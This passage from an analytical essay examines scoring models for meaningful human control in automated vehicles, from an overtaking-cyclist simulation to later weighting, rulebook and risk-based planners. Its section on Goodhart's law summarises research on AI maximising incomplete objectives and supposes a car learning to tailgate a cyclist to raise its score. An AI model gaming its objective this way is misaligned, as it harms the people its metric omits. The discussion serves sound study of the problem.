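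The equations reproduce this pattern if one supplies the missing details. The following reconstruction of the first encounter uses centimetres in the safety equation and the cube root in the duration equation. Tcyc is the wait plus 1.5 seconds for the manoeuvre, and equation 12 counts in steps, starting with a swing towards the kerb. The reconstruction ignores the random part of the cyclist's movement and stops her at the kerb. The car stays halfway between her and the centre line and plans to pass at 12 metres per second.

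Knowledge is 0.4 and capacity is 1, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The left side of the decision is therefore 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 times the safety reason.

| Wait | Cyclist's distance from the kerb | Gap on each side of the car | Rsafe | 0.8 × Rsafe | Rdur | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.50 m | 0.35 m | 0.43 | 0.343 | 0.899 | No |
| 5.5 s | 1.10 m | 0.05 m | 0 | 0 | 0.618 | No |
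| 7.1 s | 0 m | 0.60 m | 0.64 | 0.515 | 0.590 | No |
| 16.2 s | 0 m | 0.60 m | 0.64 | 0.515 | 0.507 | Yes |

After 7.1 seconds the cyclist is right at the kerb and the car has the most room it will get, but it does not pass because too little time has gone by. Three swings later, after 16.2 seconds, the car has the same room, and it now passes because the duration reason is lower. The score at that moment is 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 1.55.

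The car starts to overtake when the cyclist is at the kerb, just before she swings back. About 1.2 seconds into the manoeuvre, she crosses the car's line and the program records a bad experience. With one bad pass out of two, the car's capacity at the second encounter is 0.5.

In the same reconstruction, by contrast, a car with knowledge and capacity both at 1 passes the cyclist after 0.1 seconds, with a safety reason of only 0.49 and a score of about 2.4. It also misses her, because the wave is carrying her towards the kerb when the car sets off. Tracing accounts for 0.6 points of the rise in the score. The decision rule lets an experienced car accept a smaller gap, so the duration reason also rises while the safety reason falls.

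### The reported results

Calvert and Mecacci found that over the 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer and the score tended to rise. The passing distance also varied between encounters, as one would expect when the cyclist's position varies. They attributed the higher score to increases in safety, in satisfaction of the wish for a short trip, and in knowledge and capacity. The safety reason falls with experience in the reconstruction, which therefore does not match their program exactly.

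The car's speed hardly changed. Calvert and Mecacci report that it did not depart from the desired 12 metres per second for acceptable parameter values, and that the choice of distance mattered more than the choice of speed. This result gives some indication of how to read the duration equation. Suppose that the gaps are in centimetres, that the car has 0.35 metres on each side, and that Tcyc covers only the manoeuvre. Tracking then takes these values:

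| Speed | Tracking with the cube root | Tracking with three times the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 8 m/s | 1.28 | 0.88 |
| 10 m/s | 1.30 | 0.86 |
| 12 m/s | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| 13 m/s | 1.31 | 0.81 |

The cube root makes 12 metres per second the best speed, as reported, whereas with three times the square root, slowing down would be better. The cube root is therefore the more likely reading, if the assumption about centimetres is right.

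But this works only if Tcyc leaves out the wait. After a wait of five seconds, tracking with the cube root is 1.09 at 10 metres per second and 1.06 at 12, so the car would slow down if Tcyc included the wait. Yet the duration reason falls during an encounter only if Tcyc includes the wait, while the constant speed fits better if Tcyc excludes it. The program may have used different times for the decision to pass and the choice of speed, or it may have limited the speed in a way the article does not describe.

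Calvert and Mecacci give conflicting accounts of the passing time. They write in their results section that a more experienced car passes the cyclist in a shorter time, which improves the duration reason. They write in their discussion that travel time increased over the encounters and that this led to a higher score. The second statement is probably a slip, because a longer time lowers the duration reason in equation 5, and with it the score.

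## What the model's results show and what they assume

In their abstract, Calvert and Mecacci write that the overtaking case "shows the validity of the developed approach". Over the 200 encounters, the score tended to rise, bad passes became rarer and the car passed sooner. Some of these results depend on how the rules interact in the simulation, but others follow from the equations alone, so a reader could have predicted them without running the program.

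### Results that the equations guarantee

Knowledge rises from 0.4 towards 1 regardless of how the passes go. If capacity stays at 1, this rise alone can add as much as 0.6 to the score. In the reconstruction, that was nearly three quarters of the difference in score between a beginner car and a fully experienced one.

Bad passes reduce this gain but don't remove it. With the values that Calvert and Mecacci chose, the capacity equation simplifies to 1 − B/k, the share of passes that went well. If a car learns nothing and continues to have a bad pass with one cyclist in ten, its capacity is 0.9. Its tracing value still climbs from 0.36 towards 0.9 as the encounters add up, although the car is as dangerous as it was at the start.

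The model assumes that knowledge grows with experience, which is reasonable for human drivers because they learn from practice. But tracing requires a person to understand the system, and the model attributes knowledge to "the vehicle/driver" of a car that drives itself. Such a car can pass 200 cyclists without anyone learning anything about it, unless an engineer studies the records.

| Reported result | Where it comes from |
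|---|---|
| The score tends to rise | Partly guaranteed, because knowledge rises with every encounter |
| The car passes sooner | Largely built in, because a car with more knowledge can pass at a lower safety value |
| The speed stays at 12 m/s | Depends on the settings; the article reports it for "acceptable parameter values" without defining "acceptable" |
| Bad passes become rarer | Not guaranteed |

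Bad passes could have become more common as the car gained experience. Each one adds a centimetre to the planned distance, which should help, but the car also accepts smaller gaps as it learns. In the reconstruction, the experienced car does better because it sets off while the cyclist is still moving towards the kerb. Her swing to that side and back takes about 1.57 seconds and the pass takes 1.5, so the car finishes just before she returns. If she swayed every two seconds instead of every 3.1, the car would set off equally early, and she would cross its line about a second into the pass.

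The original program may have improved for some other reason. A drop in bad passes alone doesn't show whether the car became more careful or just happened to set off at a better point in the cyclist's swing.

Calvert and Mecacci could have helped to separate these explanations by comparing their car with simpler ones in the same simulation, such as a car whose knowledge stays at 0.4 or one that always keeps the same distance. If the simpler cars' bad passes also became rarer, learning would not explain the improvement. Calvert and Mecacci had a fair reason to reject outside benchmarks, since some ethical risks may be unquantifiable, but that reason does not rule out a comparison within the simulation.

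### Adding or multiplying the two conditions

Calvert and Mecacci call it arbitrary that they added tracking to tracing and gave the two equal weight, and say that no evidence speaks for or against this. The theory does give a reason against adding, because it makes both conditions necessary. In a sum, a high value for one makes up for a low value for the other:

| | Tracking | Tracing | Sum | Product |
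|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

System A has a high tracking value because it satisfies people's reasons well, but a low tracing value because hardly anyone understands it. It ranks above the other system if an engineer adds the two values and below it if she multiplies them. Calvert and Mecacci multiplied knowledge by capacity on the grounds that either is useless without the other. That reason would equally justify multiplying tracking by tracing.

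The two conditions also have unequal influence on the sum. Tracking adds two reasons and can reach nearly 2, while tracing cannot exceed 1. If the engineer averages the two reasons instead, tracking falls to 0.6 for System A and 0.3 for System B. System B then scores higher even by addition, with 0.9 to System A's 0.8.

Multiplication has weaknesses too. It needs a true zero on both scales, and it still lets a very high value outweigh a poor one. A system with tracking of 1.9 and tracing of 0.2 has a product of 0.38, which is higher than System B's. A stricter engineer could use the lower of the two values, which would require making the scales comparable, or require a minimum for each, which she would have to choose.

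The car would behave the same in the simulation under any of these rules, because it doesn't use the total to make decisions. The choice of rule would matter to a regulator who used the total to rank vehicles.

### A high score without control

The tracking value measures how far two reasons are satisfied, whereas tracking itself requires behaviour that would change if people's reasons changed. Suppose a car on a wide road ignores cyclists completely but happens to pass one at 12 metres per second with 1.5 metres on each side. With gaps in centimetres and the cube root, its safety value is 1 and its duration value is 0.90, so its tracking value is 1.90.

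Now suppose that another car responds to every relevant reason. It meets a cyclist on the narrow lane and follows her for a minute because there isn't enough room to pass. With 0.35 metres available on each side, its tracking value is about 0.83. The car that ignores cyclists gets more than twice that value, so a higher value can simply mean that the road was easier.

An engineer could test for responsiveness by keeping the road the same and changing a reason, such as making the passenger less hurried to see whether the car waits longer. The model allows this test, but the result would show in the car's behaviour, and the score would not necessarily rise.

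### Optimising a score that leaves values out

A score can also become less reliable when a machine tries to maximise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The overtaking model uses the gap between the car and the centre line as a measure of the safety of oncoming traffic. The car therefore places itself exactly halfway between the cyclist and the line even when there is no oncoming traffic to protect.

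In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In their model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives an objective that mentions fewer than L attributes and keeps changing the world to increase its score. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they tell the system to maximise only the first two. Overall value rises at first and then falls, as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being for small gains in the other two.

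In the model, if the process settles, every omitted attribute provably ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the score includes, so the process would not have settled.

The lowest possible level may be tolerable, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's welfare is bound to fall below any given level. The first condition is that, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

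The cyclist case meets these conditions only in part:

- The theorems assume that the robot's score always rises with each attribute it counts. In the overtaking model, the safety value stops at 1, and the duration value falls when the car exceeds its desired speed.
- The car can choose only a distance and a speed, on a street where both have narrow limits, so it cannot change its world very much.
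- Nothing that the model omits can get worse in the simulation, because it does not exist there. On a real street, an oncoming driver could be killed, which is surely far enough for an attribute to fall.

Some omitted values also improve together with values that the score counts. Suppose the cyclist's comfort depends on the gap beside her and deserves as much weight as her safety. If she is at her default position, the car should then pass 0.47 metres from her instead of 0.35. Leaving out her comfort makes the gap 12 centimetres narrower, a real but limited loss, because counting her safety already widens the gap.

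The theorems therefore do not show that maximising the score would end in disaster on the modelled street. The danger grows when the car can choose more of its own behaviour. A car that could set its own following distance might learn that driving close behind a cyclist makes her pull over. The car would then pass sooner and with more room, so both reasons would be better satisfied. This would frighten the cyclist, but the score does not count her fear while the car is behind her.

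One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined is to stop the robot from changing any omitted attribute. If its objective is the person's full welfare with those attributes fixed at their starting values, every gain in its score is a real gain in welfare. A modeller who fixes everything outside the case and uses g(x) = F(x, z₀) relies on the same reasoning. But nobody has written down F, so Calvert and Mecacci could not derive their score from it. A real car also can't keep everything else fixed, since overtaking may frighten the cyclist and encourage the driver behind to follow.

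The other remedy is for people to keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can produce steady improvement if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The 2020 car revises its passing distance and its record of experience, but never the list of reasons that count. Later work on MHC gives revision a larger role. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) extends the approach to whole systems and includes ways to improve MHC through updating, which may be implicit and proximal or explicit and distal. One proposition accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that MHC is "not an end-state but a principle" to guide design. On that view, a manufacturer should not aim for the highest possible score.

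### What a toy model can show

Economists often learn from models that are far less realistic than this one. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, discusses Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which uses only a grid of 64 squares and two kinds of coin. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. The coins soon end up in separate neighbourhoods, although the rule doesn't require any coin to have a majority of its own kind around it. The model refutes the claim that segregation must come from deliberate policy or strong prejudice, because it shows one way it could arise without either.

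The overtaking model answers a similar doubt, that MHC is too vague to use in a calculation. Calvert and Mecacci wrote a rule that takes two human reasons and a record of experience and returns a decision to pass or wait. The rule runs with a change of units like the one in the reconstruction. Their model is less instructive than Schelling's in one respect, because the rise in knowledge is one of the rules for the car, whereas Schelling's rules for the coins did not include segregation.

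Writing the rule down also exposes a trade-off that a manufacturer could otherwise leave buried in software. The car accepts less safety the longer it waits. With the assumptions of the reconstruction, one can calculate the smallest gap on each side at which it would pass at 12 metres per second:

| Wait | Beginner (knowledge 0.4, capacity 1) | Fully experienced car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Would not pass at any gap | 37 cm |
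| 5 s | 86 cm | 26 cm |
| 15 s | 60 cm | 23 cm |
| 30 s | 49 cm | 21 cm |
| 60 s | 42 cm | 20 cm |

An experienced car that has waited a minute would pass with little more than half the room it required at the start. A cyclists' organisation might reasonably ask the manufacturer why a machine should become impatient at all, and it would not need to know the philosophy of control to do so.

An engineer can also compare settings. If she lowers the weight on time from 0.8 to 0.4, the experienced car requires a gap of 29 centimetres after a minute instead of 20. This comparison is easier to interpret than a change in the MHC score, because a centimetre means the same thing under both settings. But it does not show which setting is better, and no cyclist, passenger or legislator has endorsed either distance.

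Schelling hoped to explain real cities as well as refute a claim about what is possible. Sugden points out that a result about the model becomes only a theorem if one lists all its assumptions as conditions. Nothing about Baltimore follows from the statement that if people lived on a grid, came in two kinds and moved by this rule, they would separate. To apply the result to a real city, a reader has to infer that similar causes have similar effects there. Sugden thinks this inference is more reasonable when the model describes a credible world, one that could exist given what we know about how the real world works. He compares such models to realistic novels, whose characters are invented but behave as people might.

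A credible model's assumptions must also fit together. Sugden criticises models in which people are perfectly rational in one situation and follow crude rules of thumb in another, with no reason for the difference. The modelled car is similarly inconsistent. It reconsiders its plan ten times a second while it waits but never during the pass, although a car with such good sensors would presumably keep using them.

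Even a fully credible simulated street would support only conclusions about causes, such as whether impatience in cars causes more bad passes. It could not show that the score measures control, because that depends on what control is.

### Testing whether a result survives changes

A modeller who cannot make a model realistic can make several unrealistic ones and see what they have in common. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966 and summed it up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The practice is now called robustness analysis.

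In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) explains the method with models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, the average ratio of predators to prey is rb/m, where r is the prey's growth rate, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so prey become more abundant relative to predators. This result still holds with a limit on how many prey the habitat can support, and again with a limit on how much each predator can eat. The first limit, however, removes the simplest model's endless regular cycles.

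Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that getting the same result from several models proves little unless at least one of them is known to be true, since false models can all produce the same false result. Weisberg replied that robustness analysis shows that a certain result follows if a certain causal structure is present and nothing else interferes. Researchers must still check by observation whether that structure is present in the case they are studying.

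Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, distinguish changes to a model's settings, its assumptions and its whole technique. All of them would be useful here:

| Type of analysis | What the modeller changes | Example for the overtaking model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | A numerical setting | The speed at which knowledge grows |
| Structural | An assumption | Whether the car can brake during a pass |
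| Representational | The modelling technique | A simulated cyclist who makes her own decisions, instead of a formula for her position |

The first kind of change already affects the outcome. In the reconstruction, what happens after the bad pass in the first encounter depends on h, the unknown exponent in the knowledge equation. If h is 1, the car passes the second cyclist after about 32 seconds. If h is 0.5 or 0.2, it does not pass her within the 60 seconds allowed. Calvert and Mecacci say that the car always has enough time to attempt a pass, so they may have used a higher exponent, or their program may have differed from the reconstruction in some other way.

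Houkes and colleagues note that a fragile result can be as valuable as a robust one, because it shows the modeller which assumption the result depends on. Here, an engineer would learn that she must measure how quickly knowledge grows before trusting any of the model's predictions about early encounters.

The car's impatience is much more robust. It appears with either reading of the duration equation and with any positive weight on time. In Weisberg's form, the result is that if a vehicle passes once safety exceeds a threshold, and the threshold falls as it waits, then it will accept smaller gaps after longer waits, provided that nothing else interferes. But all these variants share one decision rule, and the philosopher William Wimsatt warned that robustness can be an illusion when models are less independent than they seem. To find out whether real automated cars behave this way, a modeller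 would have to examine their software or test them on the road.

### A second cyclist and a junction

In Sugden's example, someone who has seen segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit may expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. By the same reasoning, a result from the modelled street might hold on another straight street with the same lane width and one cyclist who rides the same way, but adding a second cyclist would change the problem.

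If the second cyclist rides ten metres ahead of the first and the car has to pass both in one manoeuvre, it must gain 22 metres instead of 12, which takes 2.75 seconds instead of 1.5. The experienced car in the reconstruction avoided the first cyclist because the pass took slightly less time than her swing to the kerb side and back. If the second cyclist sways in time with the first, she will swing across the car's line just before it reaches her.

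The safety equation doesn't extend easily either. An engineer might add a third logarithm for the gap to the second cyclist. With 35 centimetres in each gap, the safety value would then rise from 0.43 to 0.64, even though the pass puts another person at risk. She could avoid this by using only the smaller of the two gaps to the cyclists, but then endangering two people would count no more than endangering one. To choose a formula, she first has to decide how much the second cyclist's safety should weigh against the passenger's time.

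At a junction, the centre line may disappear, which leaves part of the safety equation without a value. The cyclist may stop or turn, so the car can no longer predict her forward movement by assuming a constant speed. Much of the danger comes from crossing paths, as when a car turns across a cyclist who is going straight on, and the sideways gap before the turn is a poor measure of that danger. The original score keeps its meaning only if sideways distance remains the main source of danger and if safety and a short trip remain the only reasons that matter. Neither condition is likely to hold at a junction with pedestrians and crossing traffic.

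The result about impatience could still apply. A car waiting to turn across a stream of cyclists would accept smaller gaps as time passed, if its software lowered the safety threshold in the same way. A red light or a fixed minimum distance would interfere with this effect, and Weisberg's conditional allows for such exceptions.

An engineer would also have to decide whether to carry over the car's count of 200 encounters or reset it. If she carried it over, the car would arrive at its first junction with a knowledge value between 0.79 and 1, depending on the exponent, and would accept small gaps in a situation it had never met. If she reset it, the car would start again at 0.4, although some of what it had learned about cyclists might still be useful. The knowledge formula doesn't help her choose, because it includes only the number of encounters and not what the car learned from them.

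## Later models: several people, adjustable weights and ranked rules

In the 2020 model, the cyclist and the legislator have no reasons of their own. Calvert later worked with a group at Delft that gave each of them a formula. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores planned manoeuvres by how well they satisfy a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. This score covers only tracking, so it is narrower than the 2020 MHC score.

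The case is based on a real incident in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines, where overtaking is illegal, and a human driver overtook anyway. In the simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, about walking pace, on a rural road with two 3.5-metre lanes and a speed limit of 30 km/h. No traffic is oncoming, so a car that crosses the line breaks the law without endangering anyone in the other lane.

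### Three people's reasons as formulas

Each person has one reason, and a formula rates how well the car satisfies it at every moment, from 0 to 1.

| Person | Reason | Value at one moment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car keeps to its lane | 1 in the lane; e^(−0.2x) when the car is x metres over the line | 0.82 at 1 m over |
| Driver | The car does not spend long behind the cyclist | 1 at first; e^(−0.2s) once the car has followed for s seconds too long | 0.37 at 5 s too long |
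| Cyclist | The car leaves room and does not stay close for long | e^(−0.2m) × e^(−0.2u) when the car is m metres too close and has been close for u seconds too long | 0.74 at 0.5 m and 1 s |

The examples take distances in metres and times in seconds. Suryana and colleagues average each person's values over the whole manoeuvre and combine the averages:

Score = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

The three averages are F₁, F₂ and F₃, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. B is a "balance function", which equals 1 when the weights are equal. A person can also have several reasons in the framework, each with its own weight.

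The formulas contain trade-offs even before anyone chooses a weight. Because the rate is 0.2 in every formula, driving one metre over a double line lowers the policymaker's value as much as one second of excessive waiting lowers the driver's. Suryana and colleagues cite studies in which drivers grew impatient with waiting, and cyclists sped up and left less sideways space when a vehicle followed them for a long time. These findings support a curve that falls over time, but not the assumption that a metre and a second should count the same.

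Averaging over time favours a short danger over a long annoyance. If the cyclist's value is close to 0 for one second of a twenty-second manoeuvre and 1 for the rest, her average is about 0.95. If the car instead follows slightly too closely throughout, and her value stays at 0.9, her average is lower, although most cyclists would probably prefer this to a second of serious danger.

### Why the closest pass came first

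A separate planning program supplied four candidate manoeuvres: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind the cyclist. The comparison started when the score of the current manoeuvre fell below 0.7, a trigger that the group developed in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025). With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

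It is odd that the closest pass should win when one of the three people is a cyclist who wants more room. The formulas suggest an explanation. Each extra half metre of room raises the cyclist's value by about a tenth of what it was, and if the car finds that room by moving further over the line, the policymaker's value falls by about a tenth. When the cyclist's value is the lower of the two, a tenth of it is a smaller amount, so the total goes down. The following table starts from an invented cyclist's value of 0.50 and leaves out the driver:

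| Car's distance over the line | Policymaker | Cyclist | Average, equal weights | Average, cyclist counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 m | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 2.0 m | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

With equal weights, the model therefore gives less room to a cyclist who is already worse off than the policymaker. A rule that protected the worst-off person would give the cyclist more room.

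The middle position never wins in this table, and no other weights would make it win. As the car moves out, the cyclist gains more from each further half metre and the policymaker loses less. So if moving out is worthwhile at all, it is worth continuing until the cyclist has all the room she wants. Suryana and colleagues mapped the winner for every combination of weights, and they describe areas where the small gap, the large gap and staying behind win, but none where the medium gap wins alone. A compromise that people might well accept can lose under every set of weights because of the shape of the curves.

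Suryana and colleagues present this result as evidence of a conflict between the law and the other reasons, not as a recommendation to break the law. They compare it to the case of a driver who mounts the kerb to let an ambulance through.

### How a small change in the weights changes the manoeuvre

Their map also shows that a slight change in the weights can replace one manoeuvre with another. Some invented averages make the arithmetic easy to follow:

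| | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Follow | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

If the driver and the cyclist keep equal weights, the car switches from passing to following when the policymaker's weight reaches about 0.467. At 0.46, passing scores 0.654 and following scores 0.649. At 0.47, following scores 0.656 and passing scores 0.653. Nobody could seriously claim to know that the law deserves a weight of 0.47 rather than 0.46, yet this difference determines whether the car crosses a double line.

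The two totals are nearly equal at that point, but the choice could still matter if they are a poor measure of how well the manoeuvres satisfy people's reasons. The totals also treat a tenth of a point for the driver as worth a tenth of a point for the cyclist, a comparison between people that Arrow's theorem excludes. If the cyclist's curve fell twice as fast, the same weights could produce a different manoeuvre.

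Uncertain weights don't affect the choice when one option is best on every measure. In *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021) asked experts to rate thirteen harms and eight benefits under different policies for introducing AVs. The researchers called their method of combining the weights "problematic" because it scaled harms and benefits together. But the experts expected regulated commercial fleets to bring both the least harm and the most benefit, so that policy would rank first whatever the relative weight of harm and benefit. The weights do matter in choosing between passing and following, because following is better for the policymaker and worse for the other two.

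An inspector could also infer the weights from a manoeuvre. If a car passes in the invented case, and the driver and cyclist have equal weights, the policymaker's weight must be below 0.467. Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could use this method when approving vehicles, without access to the manufacturer's source code. The inference is only as reliable as the formulas, since a different curve for the policymaker would imply a different weight.

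### What the balance function can and cannot do

Suryana and colleagues hold that a system compromises MHC if it ignores a relevant person's reasons altogether. They introduced the balance function to discourage this. It compares the actual weights with an ideal set, normally one third for each of the three people:

B = (1 − D / L) × M

D is the root mean square difference between the actual and ideal weights. L is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights, which is 0.577 for three equal weights. M is the smallest ratio between anyone's actual weight and their ideal weight. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

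- D = 0.189, so 1 − D / L = 0.673
- M = 0.2 / 0.333 = 0.6
- B = 0.673 × 0.6 = 0.40

The preprint reports 0.487 for the same weights, which equals (1 − 0.189) × 0.6. The calculation apparently left out the division by L in the printed formula. The group also published a conference version, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025).

The error does not change which manoeuvre the car selects, because B depends only on the weights and so multiplies every manoeuvre's total by the same number. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, B is again 0.40. Following still scores higher, at 0.30 against 0.26 for passing.

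Suryana and colleagues write that a designer who wants strict obedience to the law may have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights. Adjusting the function could change which set of weights scores highest, but not which manoeuvre is best under any one set, unless B fell to zero.

B is zero when anyone's weight is zero, so every manoeuvre scores zero and the car has no basis for choosing. But if the cyclist's weight is 0.01, she can change the weighted sum by at most 0.01, and the balance function doesn't stop the car from effectively ignoring her. A minimum weight of, say, 0.2 for each person would protect her better, though somebody would have to choose the minimum.

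The balance function could also interfere with the trigger. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, even a perfect manoeuvre scores only 0.40. If the trigger applied to this total, it would always be on.

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for setting the weights or for deciding whether the weights should change with the situation. They start with equal weights but expect many real situations to call for different ones, such as more weight on safety. They also note that a formula may misrepresent the reason behind it. In their model, a policymaker objects more to crossing the line by two metres than by one, but a police officer may regard any crossing as simply illegal. They propose to study whether people feel that a vehicle takes account of their reasons.

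### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

A designer can avoid most of these numbers by ranking the reasons. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule measures how badly a manoeuvre violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority. One manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

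For example, a car that cannot stop in time for an obstacle may cross a double line to avoid it, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line. Censi and colleagues also planned a path past a stationary vehicle under two rankings of the rules. The car squeezed past inside its lane when keeping to the lane ranked above leaving enough room, and crossed the lane boundary when that order was reversed.

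A complete ranking needs no common unit. Adding up safety and time for options X and Y gave a different result under each code. If safety ranks above time, Y wins whichever code is used, because the panel rated it safer.

A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one rule may outrank another, be equivalent to it, or be incomparable with it. If room and lane-keeping are incomparable, neither the pass inside the lane nor the pass across the line is better, and slightly improving one doesn't necessarily make it better than the other. Raz's example of the two careers has the same pattern, which no single score can represent. The car still has to act, so the developers add priorities until the order is complete.

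Ranking has a serious drawback, because a higher rule outweighs a lower one however badly the lower one is violated. In an illustrative order that Censi and colleagues give for a self-driving taxi, human safety is at the top and making progress is near the bottom. A car with that order would follow a cyclist at 5 km/h for as long as the double line lasted. Five kilometres would take an hour, compared with ten minutes at the speed limit. The designer could add a higher rule against following anyone for more than two minutes, but choosing that limit would still mean trading off time against legality.

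A ranking of rules can also include explicit weights. Censi and colleagues let a designer merge rules of equal rank by multiplying each by a positive constant and adding the results. In their example of a lane change near a junction, changing a constant produced a different path.

The nuTonomy software used about fifteen rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that about 200 rules, in about a dozen ranked groups, would cover all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. This suggests that there are few enough rules to write down, but ranking them is harder. If there are twelve groups and human safety is fixed at the top, the rest can be ordered in about forty million ways. Censi and colleagues consider all of those priorities open for discussion, and they want public debate and national or global regulation to settle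 the ones that concern safety and liability.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) also raises the question of whether one rulebook can work for a whole set of scenarios. Holists about reasons would doubt that it can, because not crossing the line may deserve priority over the cyclist's comfort on a blind bend but not on a straight, empty road.

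Adding rules is also difficult, because a designer can generally be sure of preserving the existing order of manoeuvres only by putting the new rule at the bottom. A new legal passing distance would then rank below the passenger's comfort, so the designer would have to insert it higher up and recheck the car's behaviour.

### Limiting and sharing out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, started from risk instead of satisfaction. Their planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk to every road user on each one. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, which lies between 0 and 1. Harm depends on the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle of impact and the area hit, but not on age or gender. The researchers fitted the harm model to American crash records using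 the probability of serious injury.

Risk is better founded as a measurement than the policymaker's or the cyclist's value, because researchers can compare predicted injuries with actual ones. But it leaves out anything that causes no physical injury, so a pass that terrifies the cyclist without endangering her adds nothing to her risk.

The planner first applies a maximum acceptable risk. One of the illustrations in the paper is a car behind a cyclist. Overtaking exceeds the limit, and since the car can stay where it is, the planner rules the pass out however much time it would save. A path above the limit becomes available only when there is no better kind of option. Among the acceptable paths, the planner then chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and mobility. Four principles determine the cost of risk:

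| Principle | What it adds to the cost |
|---|---|
| Lowest overall risk | The average risk of all road users |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between any two of them |
| Priority for the worst-off | The greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power of at least 1 |
| Responsibility | Nothing; it subtracts part of the risk of people who caused the danger |

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example and left the real weights, and the maximum risk, to a future social consensus. Equal weights can favour a path that makes one person worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one path gives the cyclist a risk of 0.005 and the passenger 0.001. The average is 0.003 and the difference 0.004, so these two costs add up to 0.007. On a second path, both people have a risk of 0.005. The average rises to 0.005 but the difference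 falls to zero, so the total is only 0.005. In these two formulas, raising the safest person's risk lowers the total unless overall risk has at least twice the weight of equality.

The simulations gave more encouraging results. Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 scenarios and compared it with a selfish version that considered only the risk to the car. Among the hundred highest risks for each group, the ethical planner greatly reduced those for cyclists, pedestrians and other people outside the car, while the car's own risks stayed similar. But the total harm to people outside the car in simulated accidents was similar for both planners. The researchers attributed this partly to the small number of accidents and partly to inaccuracies in the risk model. They did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

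Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the approach in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Suryana and colleagues, they object that it is unclear how designers select the ethical principles, how they resolve conflicts between them, and how the resulting decisions fit legal and social expectations. The calculation is transparent, since Geisslinger and colleagues published the equations and the code. The objection is stronger against the choice of principles and weights. Geisslinger and colleagues gave reasons for each principle and drew on recommendations from a European Commission expert group, but those reasons don't determine how much additional overall risk to accept in exchange for greater equality.

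The same objection applies to the framework of Suryana and colleagues, where anyone can read the weights but nobody has justified them. Paulo and Kirchmair later wrote a book on moral dilemmas with self-driving cars. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, they argue that the public has to decide such questions, whether it wants to or not.

### Choosing which attributes count

All these designs begin with a list of things that matter, and in most cases the designers wrote the list. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, proposed a method for compiling it. They want vehicles to use an "ethical goal function", which in its simplest form is another weighted sum:

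U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

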